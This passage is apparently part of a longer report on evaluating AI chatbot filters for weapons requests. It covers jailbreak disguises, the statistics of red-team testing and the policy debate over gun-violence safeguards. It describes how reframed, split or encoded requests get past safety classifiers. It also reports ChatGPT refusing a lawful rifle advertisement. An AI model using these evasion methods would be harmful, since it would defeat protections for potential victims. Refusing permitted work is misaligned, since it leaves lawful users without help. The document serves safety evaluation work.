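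### Why a chatbot may understand a disguise that a filter misses

People hiding a harmful purpose can claim a profession, present the request as fiction, use indirect language, or split the request into parts. Many honest users do the same things. Nurses mention their jobs, novelists ask about murders, and people break up long questions.

A filter cannot check whether someone is a police officer, because a truthful claim and a lie can use the same words. If the claim appears equally often in the allowed and blocked training examples, it should make little difference, and the verdict will depend on the information requested. For fiction, the amount of detail requested is often a better guide than the framing, since a scene rarely needs instructions that would work.

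Splitting a request into pieces creates a different problem, because each piece may be harmless by itself. The pieces may be in one message or spread over several turns, as in the earlier example of the former colleague. A filter has to put them together to recognise the request.

The chatbot is often better than the filter at understanding a reworded request. It is usually a larger model, and its task is to work out what the user wants and respond. The filter has to be small and fast, and it learned from a limited set of examples.

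Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could decode some disguised questions that the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could not. Haiku 4.5 is the basis for the second stage of Anthropic's 2026 filter. The filter doesn't always need to decode a question, because it can learn to treat unusual coding as suspicious, but an indirect question in ordinary English contains no such coding.

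Rewording a request affects an exchange classifier less because it reads the chatbot's answer along with the request. If a user splits a request into pieces, the answer contains them reassembled. The request may also explain what a substitute word in the answer means.

Cunningham and colleagues measured an advantage for this design, but it rests on few cases. Attackers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older pair of filters. At the older system's rate, 226,000 attempts would have produced about four, so the difference could be partly luck. The time attackers needed also suggests an advantage. The four attacks that got the older system to answer all the target questions took an average of 27 hours to find, while the only such attack against the exchange classifier took 100.

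The answer to a simple question about guns may add little evidence of the user's intent. If someone asks which of two rifles a character should carry, the reply names a rifle whether the user is a novelist or an attacker. An exchange classifier helps most when the answer contains something that few innocent people would need.

### What disguise costs the user

A disguise can make the chatbot's answer worse, because the model has to interpret the disguise as well as solve the problem. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss with questions that have known answers. They made models refuse harmless mathematics and biology questions, used jailbreaks to get answers anyway, and checked whether the answers were correct. They calculated the loss as

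(normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) ÷ normal accuracy.

Accuracy in mathematics fell by up to 92%, though some jailbreaks caused almost no loss.

Cunningham and colleagues ran a similar test on Claude Opus 4 with GPQA Diamond, a hard multiple-choice science exam. The model's accuracy was 74.2% on plain questions but 32.3% and 49% under two disguises that split up the request and obscured the answer. Those are losses of 56% and 34% by the formula above. Guessing among the four options would get about 25%, so the model did only slightly better than chance under the first disguise.

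Jailbreaks reduce accuracy less in more capable models. Zhu and colleagues tested 28 jailbreaks on five biology and science tests and used the best of ten ways of asking for each combination. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it could reason at length. The researchers expect future models to lose even less, and they advise developers not to rely on jailbroken models giving poor answers as a safeguard.

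The loss also depends on how much reasoning the question needs. Across all models, accuracy fell by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which needs the most reasoning of the five tests, and by 12.0% on the one that relies most on recalling facts. The strongest models lost almost nothing on factual recall. In a preliminary test of a multi-step task, a version of Opus 4.6 lost 40%.

Like the earlier fifty-step example, a long CBRN project is therefore more exposed to these losses than questions about common guns, which need only a few widely known facts. A model that normally answered such gun questions correctly 90% of the time would still be right 79% of the time after a 12% relative loss in accuracy.

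Someone asking a simple question may not need an elaborate disguise. When Zhu and colleagues disguised science questions in plain language, such as role play, every model above Haiku 4.5 lost less than 10% of its accuracy. They did not test advice about guns or knives, but their results give little reason to expect that disguising a question about a common weapon would make the answer useless.

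## How can anyone tell whether a filter works?

A developer can test a filter by itself on texts that people have labelled harmful or harmless. This measures the filter's recall and false positive rate but not how much protection it adds, because the chatbot would have refused some of the blocked requests anyway. To measure the added protection, testers compare the chatbot's answers with and without the filter. If 1,000 requests produce 200 harmful answers without the filter and 40 with it, the filter prevents 80% of the harmful answers.

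The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), guidance from an industry group, also recommends testing the model and the finished product separately. When a product fails in another language, the problem may be in the model's refusals, the filter or both, and each needs a different fix.

These tests have four steps: choosing requests, collecting answers, grading them and summarising the results. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a large example, in which an international network of AI safety institutes and other public bodies tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The network tested models rather than separate filters, but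 a filter test can go wrong in the same ways.

### Choosing the requests

The full set had 699 requests: 251 jailbreak attempts, 148 requests about privacy, and 100 each about intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Of these, 400 came from AILuminate, the MLCommons test. The network did not use AILuminate's category for indiscriminate weapons, so its results do not cover CBRN weapons, and it did not score requests about guns separately.

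AILuminate tests models in English, French and Chinese, and MLCommons plans to add Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Neither list includes Khmer or Yoruba.

The institutes used both human and machine translation for the requests, and native speakers checked the results. Machine translation into Cantonese often switched to Mandarin and needed heavy editing. Even a correct translation could lose the point of a request, because some requests mentioned Japanese media figures unfamiliar elsewhere and others described acts that were not harmful under the law where the reviewers lived.

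*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) checks the translations in MultiJail, the set of harmful questions that Qin's and Yang's teams used to test their training methods. Native speakers rated 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali. They found that 40 were poor or unintelligible and another 66 had notable problems, together 11% of the total. One translation turned hot-wiring a car into warming it up. A model should help someone warm up a car, so its answer doesn't show how it handles questions about theft.

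The native speakers also examined 30 perfectly translated requests that had unusually large differences in safety between languages. They found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to American social security numbers.

Some requests were harmless even in English. A language model rated 45 of the 315 as harmless or mostly harmless, including a question about how to stop criminals from using one's credit card. On a test that counts every refusal as a success, a chatbot that refuses this question scores better than one that helps.

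Bad translations distort individual items more than overall scores. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in what Zhang and colleagues call the cross-lingual safety gap, the extra difficulty of a given request in a given language after allowing for the model's general safety and the language's general difficulty. The largest gaps were mostly in theft, property crime and weapons, so a good average score in a language is weak evidence that the model handles weapons requests safely in that language.

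Testers can't assume that English will be a chatbot's safest language either. Zhang and colleagues tested 61 configurations, each a commercial model with particular settings, and 22 of them gave unsafe answers most often in English. These included all 16 configurations of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which on average gave unsafe answers 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Misunderstood requests made up only about 2% of Grok's total, too few to explain the difference.

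### Collecting the answers

A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so it can refuse a request once and answer the same request the next time. The network based its results on a single run per language, after early checks in English and Japanese gave consistent totals. One run is enough for a rough average but can easily miss a failure that happens once in 100 tries.

Suppose a chatbot with a filter gives a harmful answer to a particular request 1% of the time. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 100 is

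1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

or 63%. A 1% failure rate may sound low, but a patient user will probably get past this filter.

Filters with the same 1% average failure rate can produce different results when requests are repeated. If a filter fails on every request 1% of the time, 100 tries at each will produce a harmful answer to about 63% of the requests. If it always fails on one request in 100 and never on the others, 100 tries at each will produce harmful answers to 1% of them. Testers can distinguish the two cases only by repeating each request. Zhang and colleagues collected ten answers to every request from each configuration and found that answers varied more in low-resource languages, so a single run is less reliable there.

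Repetition can also make a weak attack look strong. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sent 160 undisguised requests to Llama 2 7B, an older open model, 50 times each. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. An earlier study had reported 31% after trying each of the same requests once. The two studies used different judges and sampling settings, so repetition may not explain the whole difference.

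A company can also suspend an account that keeps sending harmful requests. A test that sends 100 attempts straight to the model leaves out this safeguard and may overstate what a real user could get.

### Refusals and harm

Vij and colleagues recorded whether each answer was a refusal and, separately, whether it was acceptable. Counting refusals alone would be simplest, but an answer can open with a refusal and then give harmful details, and one without a refusal can be vague, wrong or meaningless.

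In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu, the models sometimes gave a warning followed by partial harmful instructions. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, they tended to avoid a blunt "no", which would seem impolite, so a program that searches for standard refusal phrases could miss a refusal. Lemofouet and colleagues review a test covering 12 Indian languages, in which requiring answers in a rigid data format raised the number of refusals without preventing jailbreaks.

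Testers can also err by treating every answer as dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) cautions that a chatbot's compliance with a request may not indicate risk, because it does not show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

Anthropic's grading method measures how much detail an answer contains. For each test question, a language model writes a rubric listing criteria that a harmful answer would meet. Separate calls to a language model then check how many of these criteria an answer meets. Cunningham and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as an answer from a model without safeguards. For example, if the answer from the model without safeguards meets 12 criteria, a guarded model's answer counts as harmful if it meets six or more.

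An attack counted as a serious vulnerability only if it met this standard on at least six of eight questions. This threshold makes sense for a long CBRN project in which an attacker needs many answers. But the count doesn't measure how many harmful answers got through, because it excludes attacks that got complete answers to five or fewer questions.

The rubric would work less well for conventional weapons. If someone who has threatened a colleague asks which of two guns to carry, a complete answer may be a single word, so it is unclear what half the detail would mean. A grader would have to decide whether the chatbot should have helped this person at all, which depends on the rest of the conversation.

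### Checking an automated judge

People can't read millions of answers, so most researchers use a language model to judge them and check a sample by hand. Aziz and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to identify refusals in 23 languages and compared 600 of its verdicts with human ones. They matched 92.5% of the time.

That figure needs a baseline, because two graders would sometimes agree even if their verdicts were unrelated. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

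κ = (*A* − *C*) ÷ (1 − *C*).

Here *A* is the share of cases on which the graders agreed, and *C* is the share expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Aziz and colleagues report a kappa of 0.787, which implies that *C* was about 0.648:

(0.925 − 0.648) ÷ (1 − 0.648) ≈ 0.787.

The judge thus achieved about 79% of the possible improvement over chance. The correction for chance is large because people labelled only about a fifth of the sampled answers as refusals, a share inferred from the published scores. A judge that never reported a refusal would therefore have agreed with people nearly 80% of the time, but its kappa would have been 0.

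The judge more often reported a refusal where people saw none than missed one that people saw. The models' true refusal rates are therefore probably somewhat lower than the published ones, including the average of 43.9% for harmful requests in low-resource languages. The effect on selectivity is less clear, because the same error also inflates the measured refusal rate for harmless requests.

Agreement across all languages can hide a poor result in one of them. If the 600 examples were spread evenly, each language would have only 26. Vij and colleagues compared human and automated verdicts by language and found disagreement in these shares of cases:

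| Language | Disagreement |
|---|---:|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| Cantonese, English, Malay, Swahili | 5% or less each |

The judge was least reliable in Japanese and did much better in Swahili, although Japanese has far more text online. The figures are only roughly comparable, though. Most languages had few human graders, and the Cantonese set contained no jailbreak attempts, which caused the most disagreement in the other languages except English.

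The most common cause of disagreement was an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful content. The judge often accepted these answers, which made the models look safer than they were.

Zhang and colleagues found better agreement with a newer judge, GPT-5.2. Its kappa against two human graders was 0.80 to 0.83 on 300 answers in ten languages. But native speakers helped with only Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and the graders relied on Google Translate for the other languages, including Swahili and Javanese. A translation can hide the same nuance that the judge missed in the original. There is little direct evidence that judges work well in low-resource languages, though they may.

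Similar automated scores across languages are not enough to show that a filter works. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, from Singapore's AI safety institute, reports that the automated results of a network test looked fairly comparable across languages, but people who spoke the languages found errors in them. Researchers can also check whether an LLM judge gives the same verdict on the same item in different languages, as *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) does, but a judge that accepts harmful answers with warnings in every language would pass that check.

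#### How a judge's errors change the result

Let *h* be the true share of harmful answers, *T* the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and *F* the share of harmless answers that it wrongly calls harmful. The judge will then report a harmful share of

*T* × *h* + *F* × (1 − *h*).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems are equally unsafe, with *h* = 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The judge still labels 60% of the first system's answers harmful and 46% of the second's, solely because its error rates differ between the two systems. *T* is 90% and *F* is 30% for the first system, while *T* is 76% and *F* is 16% for the second.

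False alarms matter even more when a filter works well. If only 1% of answers are harmful, *T* is 90% and *F* is 2%, the judge will report

0.90 × 1% + 0.02 × 99% ≈ 2.9%,

almost three times the true rate. Researchers who know *T* and *F* can solve the equation for *h* and correct the result, but they have to measure both for each system they compare.

### Averages and rare failures

Human graders judged the answers of the network's two models acceptable 85.1% and 73.7% of the time on average. Most other languages scored below English, by no more than about 10 to 15%. Both models did worst on jailbreak attempts, and in Japanese, Korean and Swahili at least one of them gave acceptable answers to only about half.

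The network later tested AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Their pass rates were lower, at about 40% in English, according to the UK AI Security Institute. Pass rates in English were only slightly higher than in other languages overall, and in some cases they were lower.

An average like 85.1% covers five very different kinds of harm. Even the full set had only 100 requests about violent crime, so a score of 85% for that category would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The Cantonese set had no requests about violent crime. The Frontier Model Forum recommends reporting results by language, kind of harm and method of attack instead of as a single score.

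Percentages become less useful when a filter fails very rarely, so testers count the serious vulnerabilities they find. In the earlier comparison of Anthropic's filters, attackers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the older pair and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. An interval around each count shows how much of the difference could be luck.

If vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a constant rate, the number found follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of finding exactly *k* when the expected number is *m* is

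e^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* ÷ *k*!,

where *k*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*. A 95% interval contains the values of *m* that fit the observed count reasonably well. For a count of 13, it runs from 6.9 to 22.2. If *m* were 6.9, attackers would find 13 or more only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 22.2, they would find 13 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both ends by 695 gives the interval per thousand queries. The table applies the same method to all four of Anthropic's systems.

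| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per thousand | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate request and answer filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Probe, then probe and filter combined | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

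The intervals for the first two systems overlap almost completely, though the systems could still differ in strength. The exchange classifier received 24.5% of their combined queries. If both systems were equally strong, it would account for two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about 25% of the time, so the counts are only weak evidence that it is stronger.

These intervals are too narrow, because the queries were not independent. An attacker who finds a promising approach may use thousands of queries to refine it. Anthropic also changed the questions and the rewards before testing the cascade, so the attackers were not doing quite the same task.

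If a filter fails in none of *n* independent tries, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. For example, a filter that doesn't fail on any of 300 requests could still have a failure rate of about 1%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result, meaning no harmful answers, should change someone's mind. A clean result on 520 requests is about 14 times as likely if the harm rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, so it is strong evidence for the lower rate. It is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it is weak evidence for the lower of those rates. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, concludes that current public tests are large enough for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

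For conventional weapons, a few hundred well-chosen conversations could reveal a large improvement, because the chatbots in the CCDH test assisted so often. A filter for CBRN weapons may fail too rarely for a test of that size to detect, and needs testers who search for its weaknesses.

### Testers who adapt

A fixed test set measures the share of attacks a filter blocks, using attacks that people wrote before they knew how the filter would respond. A filter that blocks 99 of 100 such attacks scores 99%, but an attacker who discovers the remaining one can use it every time.

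Developers can also improve a filter's score on a public test without making the filter more secure, for example by training it on questions similar to those in the test. Test questions can leak into training data by accident. The Frontier Model Forum warns that leaks are harder to detect in translated tests, because a model may have learned from the English original. It recommends keeping some test sets private and replacing them regularly.

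Some testers look at what the filter blocks and adapt their approach. The UK AI Security Institute works this way with leading AI companies, and by December 2025 it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. In February 2026 it announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems.

Some filters are much harder to break than others. The institute's December report compares two models released six months apart, both tested with requests about biological misuse. An expert took 10 minutes to break the first using a publicly known weakness, but more than seven hours to break the second, which required a new and complex attack. Once found, the first attack worked on 98% of requests and the second on 89%. Judged by these success rates alone, the models look almost equally weak, even though the second took about 40 times as much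 expert time to break.

Protection varies by subject. Davies (2025), an institute researcher, reports in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that getting help with biological misuse took five hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. The institute explains that some monitoring covers only one kind of misuse, and that subjects with few innocent uses are easier to protect. It also found that systems answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak. A strong result for biological weapons is therefore weak evidence of how well a product handles questions about guns.

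Adaptive tests need skilled testers to be informative. In one of Kaur's examples, a team breaks 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones, so it is nine times as likely to fail against a strong system as against a weak one. A fixed test would need about 4,400 requests to provide equally strong evidence that a harm rate is 0.05% and not 0.1%. But if the team breaks 90% of both kinds of system, its failure to break one is no evidence of which kind it is.

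Some public rankings now include attacks. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) presents a safety index that combines four public tests with one of the company's own, which checks whether refusals hold up against common types of jailbreak. The index also measures whether models answer harmless requests, so a chatbot can't top the ranking by refusing everything. The index doesn't measure how long a determined attacker would need to find a new jailbreak.

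### Why success rates from different studies can't be ranked

Two studies can report an "attack success rate" but measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a paper that reported 89% for its own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival. The 89% came from collecting 392 answers to each request, picking the most promising one and checking whether it was harmful. The 31% came from a single answer to each request. An attack that works only 1% of the time would produce at least one success in 392 independent tries 98% of the time, so the higher figure does not show that the method was better.

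The requests also differ between studies. One test drew its "harmful" requests from companies' usage policies and included ten about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A model that answered all ten would look very unsafe on this test.

Many of the most quoted figures on chatbots are not directly comparable. The CCDH test found that chatbots assisted 75% of the time, and researchers got past GPT-4's refusals 79% of the time in low-resource languages. We can't tell from these figures which problem is worse, because the first test used ordinary questions from users who had signalled violence, while the second used translated harmful requests. The tests also used different models and different definitions of success.

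A fair ranking needs the same requests, number of tries, judge and attacker effort for every system. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI tried to produce one by testing four leading models under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks them by how much an attacker would have to spend to break their safeguards reliably. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. The test covered chemical, biological and cyber attacks, so the two models that withstood it might still answer questions about guns.

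## How strict should a filter be, and who bears its mistakes?

A stricter filter misses fewer dangerous requests but flags more harmless ones. A miss can hurt people who have never used the chatbot. With a false alarm, a lawful user, such as a hunter or a novelist, loses an answer or has a stranger read the conversation.

In 2026, American prosecutors, members of Congress and the gun-control group Everytown for Gun Safety pressed chatbot companies to do more about gun violence. Writers for gun owners replied that lawful users would lose information and privacy.

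### What the prosecutors and Everytown want

Prosecutors Against Gun Violence wrote to ten companies and platforms on 3 December 2026, according to *New York prosecutors press AI companies to block help with gun violence* (2026). Twenty-one prosecutors signed the letters. They asked for five safeguards, which AsiaOne's *US prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) describes in these terms:

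1. Chatbots should withhold information that could facilitate gun violence, such as how to modify a firearm illegally, buy one without a background check or build one that nobody can trace.
2. When someone expresses an interest in firearms and shows violent or suicidal intent, the chatbot should switch to a "crisis protocol". The user should not be able to undo it by reframing the conversation or calling it role play.
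3. People should review high-risk conversations that involve firearms.
4. Companies should refer serious threats to the police or to mental health crisis teams.
5. Companies should publish their firearm policies in one place and audit them for the life of the service.

The letters cite the Tumbler Ridge shooting and the suicides of two young men who had confided in chatbots. A filter trained to stop advice on hurting other people could miss a conversation with someone who is a danger only to himself, which is one reason the proposed crisis protocol covers both self-harm and harm to others.

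Everytown published similar recommendations in late September, and *Now Everytown Is Going After AI Chatbots* (Knighton, 2026) quotes its summary at length. Everytown wants chatbots to refuse "specified types of unsafe information related to firearms", and it also wants a crisis protocol, human review, stronger procedures for police referral, and internal audits. It also wants users to be able to report dangerous answers about firearms and chatbots to tell people about safe gun practices, two ideas that the news reports on the prosecutors' letters do not mention. A chatbot that refused to discuss guns at all could not tell people about safe practices, so Everytown's proposal is narrower than a ban on the subject.

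User reports would probably catch few of the worst answers, because attackers have no reason to report an answer that helps them. Reports could still reveal answers that alarm a parent or a curious user.

On 4 June, 35 members of the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They mostly asked for information, including what the companies do when users ask about deadly weapons and whether they notify the police about planned harm. The lawmakers wrote that chatbots "have contributed to preventable loss of life" (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Reps. Valerie Foushee, Mike Thompson, Gun Violence Prevention Task Force*, 2026).

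That goes further than the public evidence, because finding advice in an attacker's chat logs doesn't prove that the advice caused deaths. The case for safeguards doesn't depend on proving this, though. A company can reasonably withhold advice from someone who has threatened to kill, even if nobody knows how much difference the advice would make.

### What gun owners say they would lose

Knighton, who writes for the gun-rights site Bearing Arms, agrees with part of Everytown's case. He thinks gun owners should work with the AI industry on the problem, and he approves of the setting that notifies him if his daughter talks to ChatGPT about self-harm. But he does not trust Everytown's definition of violence. "Defending yourself is an act of violence, after all", he writes, and he asks whether a question about self-defence should lead to human review.

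This problem is practical as well as political. Someone who asks which gun to keep at home after a threat from a former partner mentions a weapon, a named person and a possible shooting, and an attacker's request may contain all three. The filter has to identify who is threatening whom, which it cannot do by counting alarming words.

Two other Bearing Arms articles raise related complaints. Knighton (2026), in *Gun Control Groups Want to Decide What AI Can Tell You*, objects that Everytown's proposals would restrict information about firearms and make AI less useful to gun owners. Edwards (2026), in *Could Asking ChatGPT About Guns Put You on Law Enforcement's Radar?*, raises the concern that asking ChatGPT about guns could bring police scrutiny.

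The most specific example of over-refusal comes from AmmoLand, a firearms news site. Its editor says that on 29 September ChatGPT refused to help write a post advertising a discounted rifle, five days after completing a similar article about ammunition. Everytown had published its recommendations the day before the refusal, according to the title of a repost by Jews for the Preservation of Firearms Ownership (JPFO), *ChatGPT Refused AmmoLand Gun Deal Post One Day After Everytown’s AI Report* (2026).

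The timing is weak evidence that Everytown caused the refusal. Another possible cause, mentioned in the same article, is OpenAI's updated commerce policies, which are also dated 29 September and exclude firearms, ammunition and accessories from its shopping features. If those policies led to the refusal, it was a business decision about advertising and may have had nothing to do with a weapons filter.

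Chance is a third possibility. Suppose ChatGPT had always refused 10% of such requests at random. A site that made one request a day would get at least one refusal in a month with a probability of

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%.

AmmoLand would need to repeat the same request many times and compare the results with earlier ones to show that something had changed. Whatever the cause, the refusal still left the editor without help on ordinary work, since advertising a legal rifle is lawful.

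Knighton also complains that ChatGPT is "anti-gun" and tries to correct him. This complaint is about the opinions in ChatGPT's answers, which a looser filter would not change.

ChatGPT can also be too permissive and too restrictive at once. In April, another writer for the same site reported in Bearing Arms (2026) that ChatGPT had given specific recommendations about a shooting without any resistance. A product that helps with a shooting but refuses an advertisement distinguishes poorly between harmful and harmless requests, and making it stricter on every request would fix only the first problem.

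### Why most alarms would be false

Harmful exchanges are rare, so even an accurate filter can produce far more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a chatbot handles a billion exchanges, of which 10,000 are harmful. The 10,000 is an invented figure, since the companies have not published the true one. Let the filter have a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.05%. It then flags

0.95 × 10,000 = 9,500 harmful exchanges

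and

0.0005 × 999,990,000 ≈ 500,000 harmless ones.

Its precision is 9,500 ÷ 509,500, or about 1.9%. More than 98 of every 100 flags are wrong.

The assumed error rates are optimistic. A rate of 0.05% is about what Anthropic measured for its 2026 filter against CBRN weapons, a subject that few people ask about in detail. A filter for guns would probably make more mistakes, because many more lawful questions about guns resemble harmful ones.

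The result depends heavily on how common harm is. The table keeps the same filter and changes only the number of harmful exchanges.

| Harmful exchanges per billion | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 950 | 500,000 | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 500,000 | 1.9% |
| 100,000 | 95,000 | 500,000 | 16% |
| 1,000,000 | 950,000 | 499,500 | 66% |

If 10,000 exchanges were harmful, the developer would have to cut the false positive rate by a factor of about 53, to about one in 105,000, for half the flags to be correct. Without that cut, raising recall from 95% to 100% would increase precision only from 1.9% to 2.0%.

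Some users would get more false alarms than others. If 1% of the exchanges concerned guns and all the false alarms came from them, the filter would wrongly flag 500,000 of those 10 million. Gun owners would then lose 5% of their answers about guns, while the average over all users stayed at 0.05%. People who write in some languages could fare even worse, as HaloGuard's many false alarms on Indic and Southeast Asian text suggest.

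#### Automatic blocking

Whether a precision of 1.9% is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. If the system withholds the answer, about 53 harmless exchanges lose an answer for each harmful one. Let *p* be the precision, *H* the average harm that withholding a harmful answer prevents, and *C* the average cost of withholding a harmless one. Blocking does more good than harm when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

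With the figures above, blocking an answer is justified only if *H* is more than 53 times *C*. That is almost certainly true of detailed help with a biological weapon, because the harm could be enormous and the typical user loses little if refused. For a common fact about rifles, *H* is smaller, since an attacker can often find the fact elsewhere. But if the user has just threatened to kill someone, both *p* and *H* are higher. This supports a filter that is strict about guns after a threat and permissive about them otherwise.

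#### Human review

If people spent three minutes reviewing each of the 509,500 flagged exchanges, the work would take about 25,500 hours. The company would need about 3,200 reviewers working eight-hour shifts if the billion exchanges were a single day's traffic, or about 14 full-time reviewers if they were a year's traffic.

Reviewers can also improve the precision. If they kept 90% of the harmful exchanges and only 1% of the false alarms, about 8,550 harmful and 5,000 harmless exchanges would remain, a precision of 63%. But they would have to read half a million harmless exchanges, and they would need to know each user's language, including its slang.

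#### Police referral

Sending every flag to the police without review would be indefensible at these rates, because about 98% of the reports would concern harmless exchanges. Even after review, 5,000 of the remaining 13,550 reports would be false alarms.

A harmful exchange also doesn't necessarily mean that an attack is imminent, because some users who ask for weapons advice are testing the chatbot, boasting or expressing a fantasy. If one in 100 of the truly harmful exchanges came from someone about to attack, only about 86 of the 13,550 reports, or 0.6%, would concern such a person. The police therefore need a much narrower criterion than a filter does.

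A company can get better evidence by looking at accounts instead of single exchanges. In the example, the odds that a random exchange is harmful are about 1 to 100,000. One flag multiplies those odds by the recall divided by the false positive rate:

0.95 ÷ 0.0005 = 1,900.

The odds become about 0.019 to 1, which is the 1.9% probability from before. If a second flag on the same account were independent evidence, it would multiply the odds by 1,900 again, to about 36 to 1, or a probability of 97%.

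In practice the flags would not be independent. A filter that wrongly flags a hunter's question today will probably flag a similar one next week, so the second flag adds little evidence. A reviewer should give more weight to different kinds of evidence, such as a threat, a named target and an attempt to get a weapon, than to ten flags for the same phrase.

### Testing the five demands

#### Blocking information about illegal guns

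The prosecutors' examples are a better basis for a filter than a general rule about weapons. Developers can write rules covering illegal modification, untraceable guns and purchases without a background check, and turn them into training examples, as Anthropic did for chemical weapons.

Gun laws make the boundary harder to draw because they vary by state and change over time. In some American states, a private seller can lawfully sell a gun without a background check, and many states allow people to make a gun at home. The US Supreme Court heard arguments about state and local bans on semiautomatic firearms the day before the prosecutors sent their letters. A filter that blocks only advice on illegal acts would have to account for where the user lives, while one that blocks the whole subject would also keep answers from lawyers, legislators and buyers who want to obey the law.

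The examples also leave out much of the advice that chatbots gave in the CCDH test. Someone who asks which legal rifle suits an attack does not need to modify it or avoid a background check. That request falls under the broader phrase "could facilitate gun violence", but so does nearly any fact about a gun. For such questions, the safeguard has to respond to the user's intent, as the crisis protocol is meant to do.

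#### A crisis mode that survives reframing

An ordinary filter's decision can change as the conversation changes. Suppose it blocks replies at scores of 0.7 or higher. A user's threat scores 0.8, so the filter blocks the reply. The user then says it was all for a story, and the next question about weapons scores 0.4, so the filter lets the answer through.

Software can prevent this by remembering the highest score so far:

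*M*ₜ = max(*M*ₜ₋₁, *s*ₜ),

where *s*ₜ is the score at turn *t* and *M*ₜ is the highest score up to that turn. In the example, *M* stays at 0.8 after the user changes the story, so the crisis mode stays on. The software stores the number outside the language model, and no wording in a later message can lower it.

This design also helps with long conversations. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safety features may become less reliable in long chats, according to CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*. A stored score does not weaken as a chat gets longer. But the software has to enforce the mode by using a separate filter or sending requests to a model that withholds weapons advice. If the software only adds an instruction to the conversation, the chatbot's model may not follow it.

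Detecting the threat is much harder than remembering it. If the filter misses a threat because the user wrote it indirectly or in Khmer, the crisis mode does not start. A person can also open a new conversation or account, as Van Rootselaar did after OpenAI closed hers. OpenAI's safety summaries cannot help if the company does not recognise the new account.

Memory makes false alarms last longer too. With a false positive rate of 0.05% per turn and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 50-turn conversation is

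1 − 0.9995⁵⁰ ≈ 2.5%.

An ordinary filter would spoil one reply in such a conversation, but this one would restrict every later reply. A novelist whose character makes a threat on the first page could lose help with the rest of the chapter.

Developers could reduce this burden while keeping the safeguard. The prosecutors ask that users be unable to cancel the mode by reframing their requests, but this would still allow a human reviewer to cancel it or a timer to end it. Requiring both an interest in guns and signs of violent intent also prevents many false alarms. Everytown would count only "recent discussion of firearms", which limits how far back the system looks. A chatbot in crisis mode can withhold weapons advice and still talk about the person's anger, schoolwork or need for help.

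#### Review, publication and audits

OpenAI already does much of the review that the prosecutors want. In its April 2026 statement on community safety, OpenAI describes automated systems including classifiers, reasoning models and lists of blocked content. Trained staff then assess flagged activity using the surrounding conversation and patterns of behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, close the account or ask for a deeper investigation, and users can appeal. The statement doesn't include figures for how many flags were correct or how many appeals succeeded, so outsiders can't judge how well the system works.

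Publishing firearm policies in one place is the easiest of the demands to meet. With a clear policy, hunters would know which questions are acceptable, and auditors would have something to test against. Companies may want to keep thresholds and some test questions private because attackers could use them, but they can still publish the policy itself.

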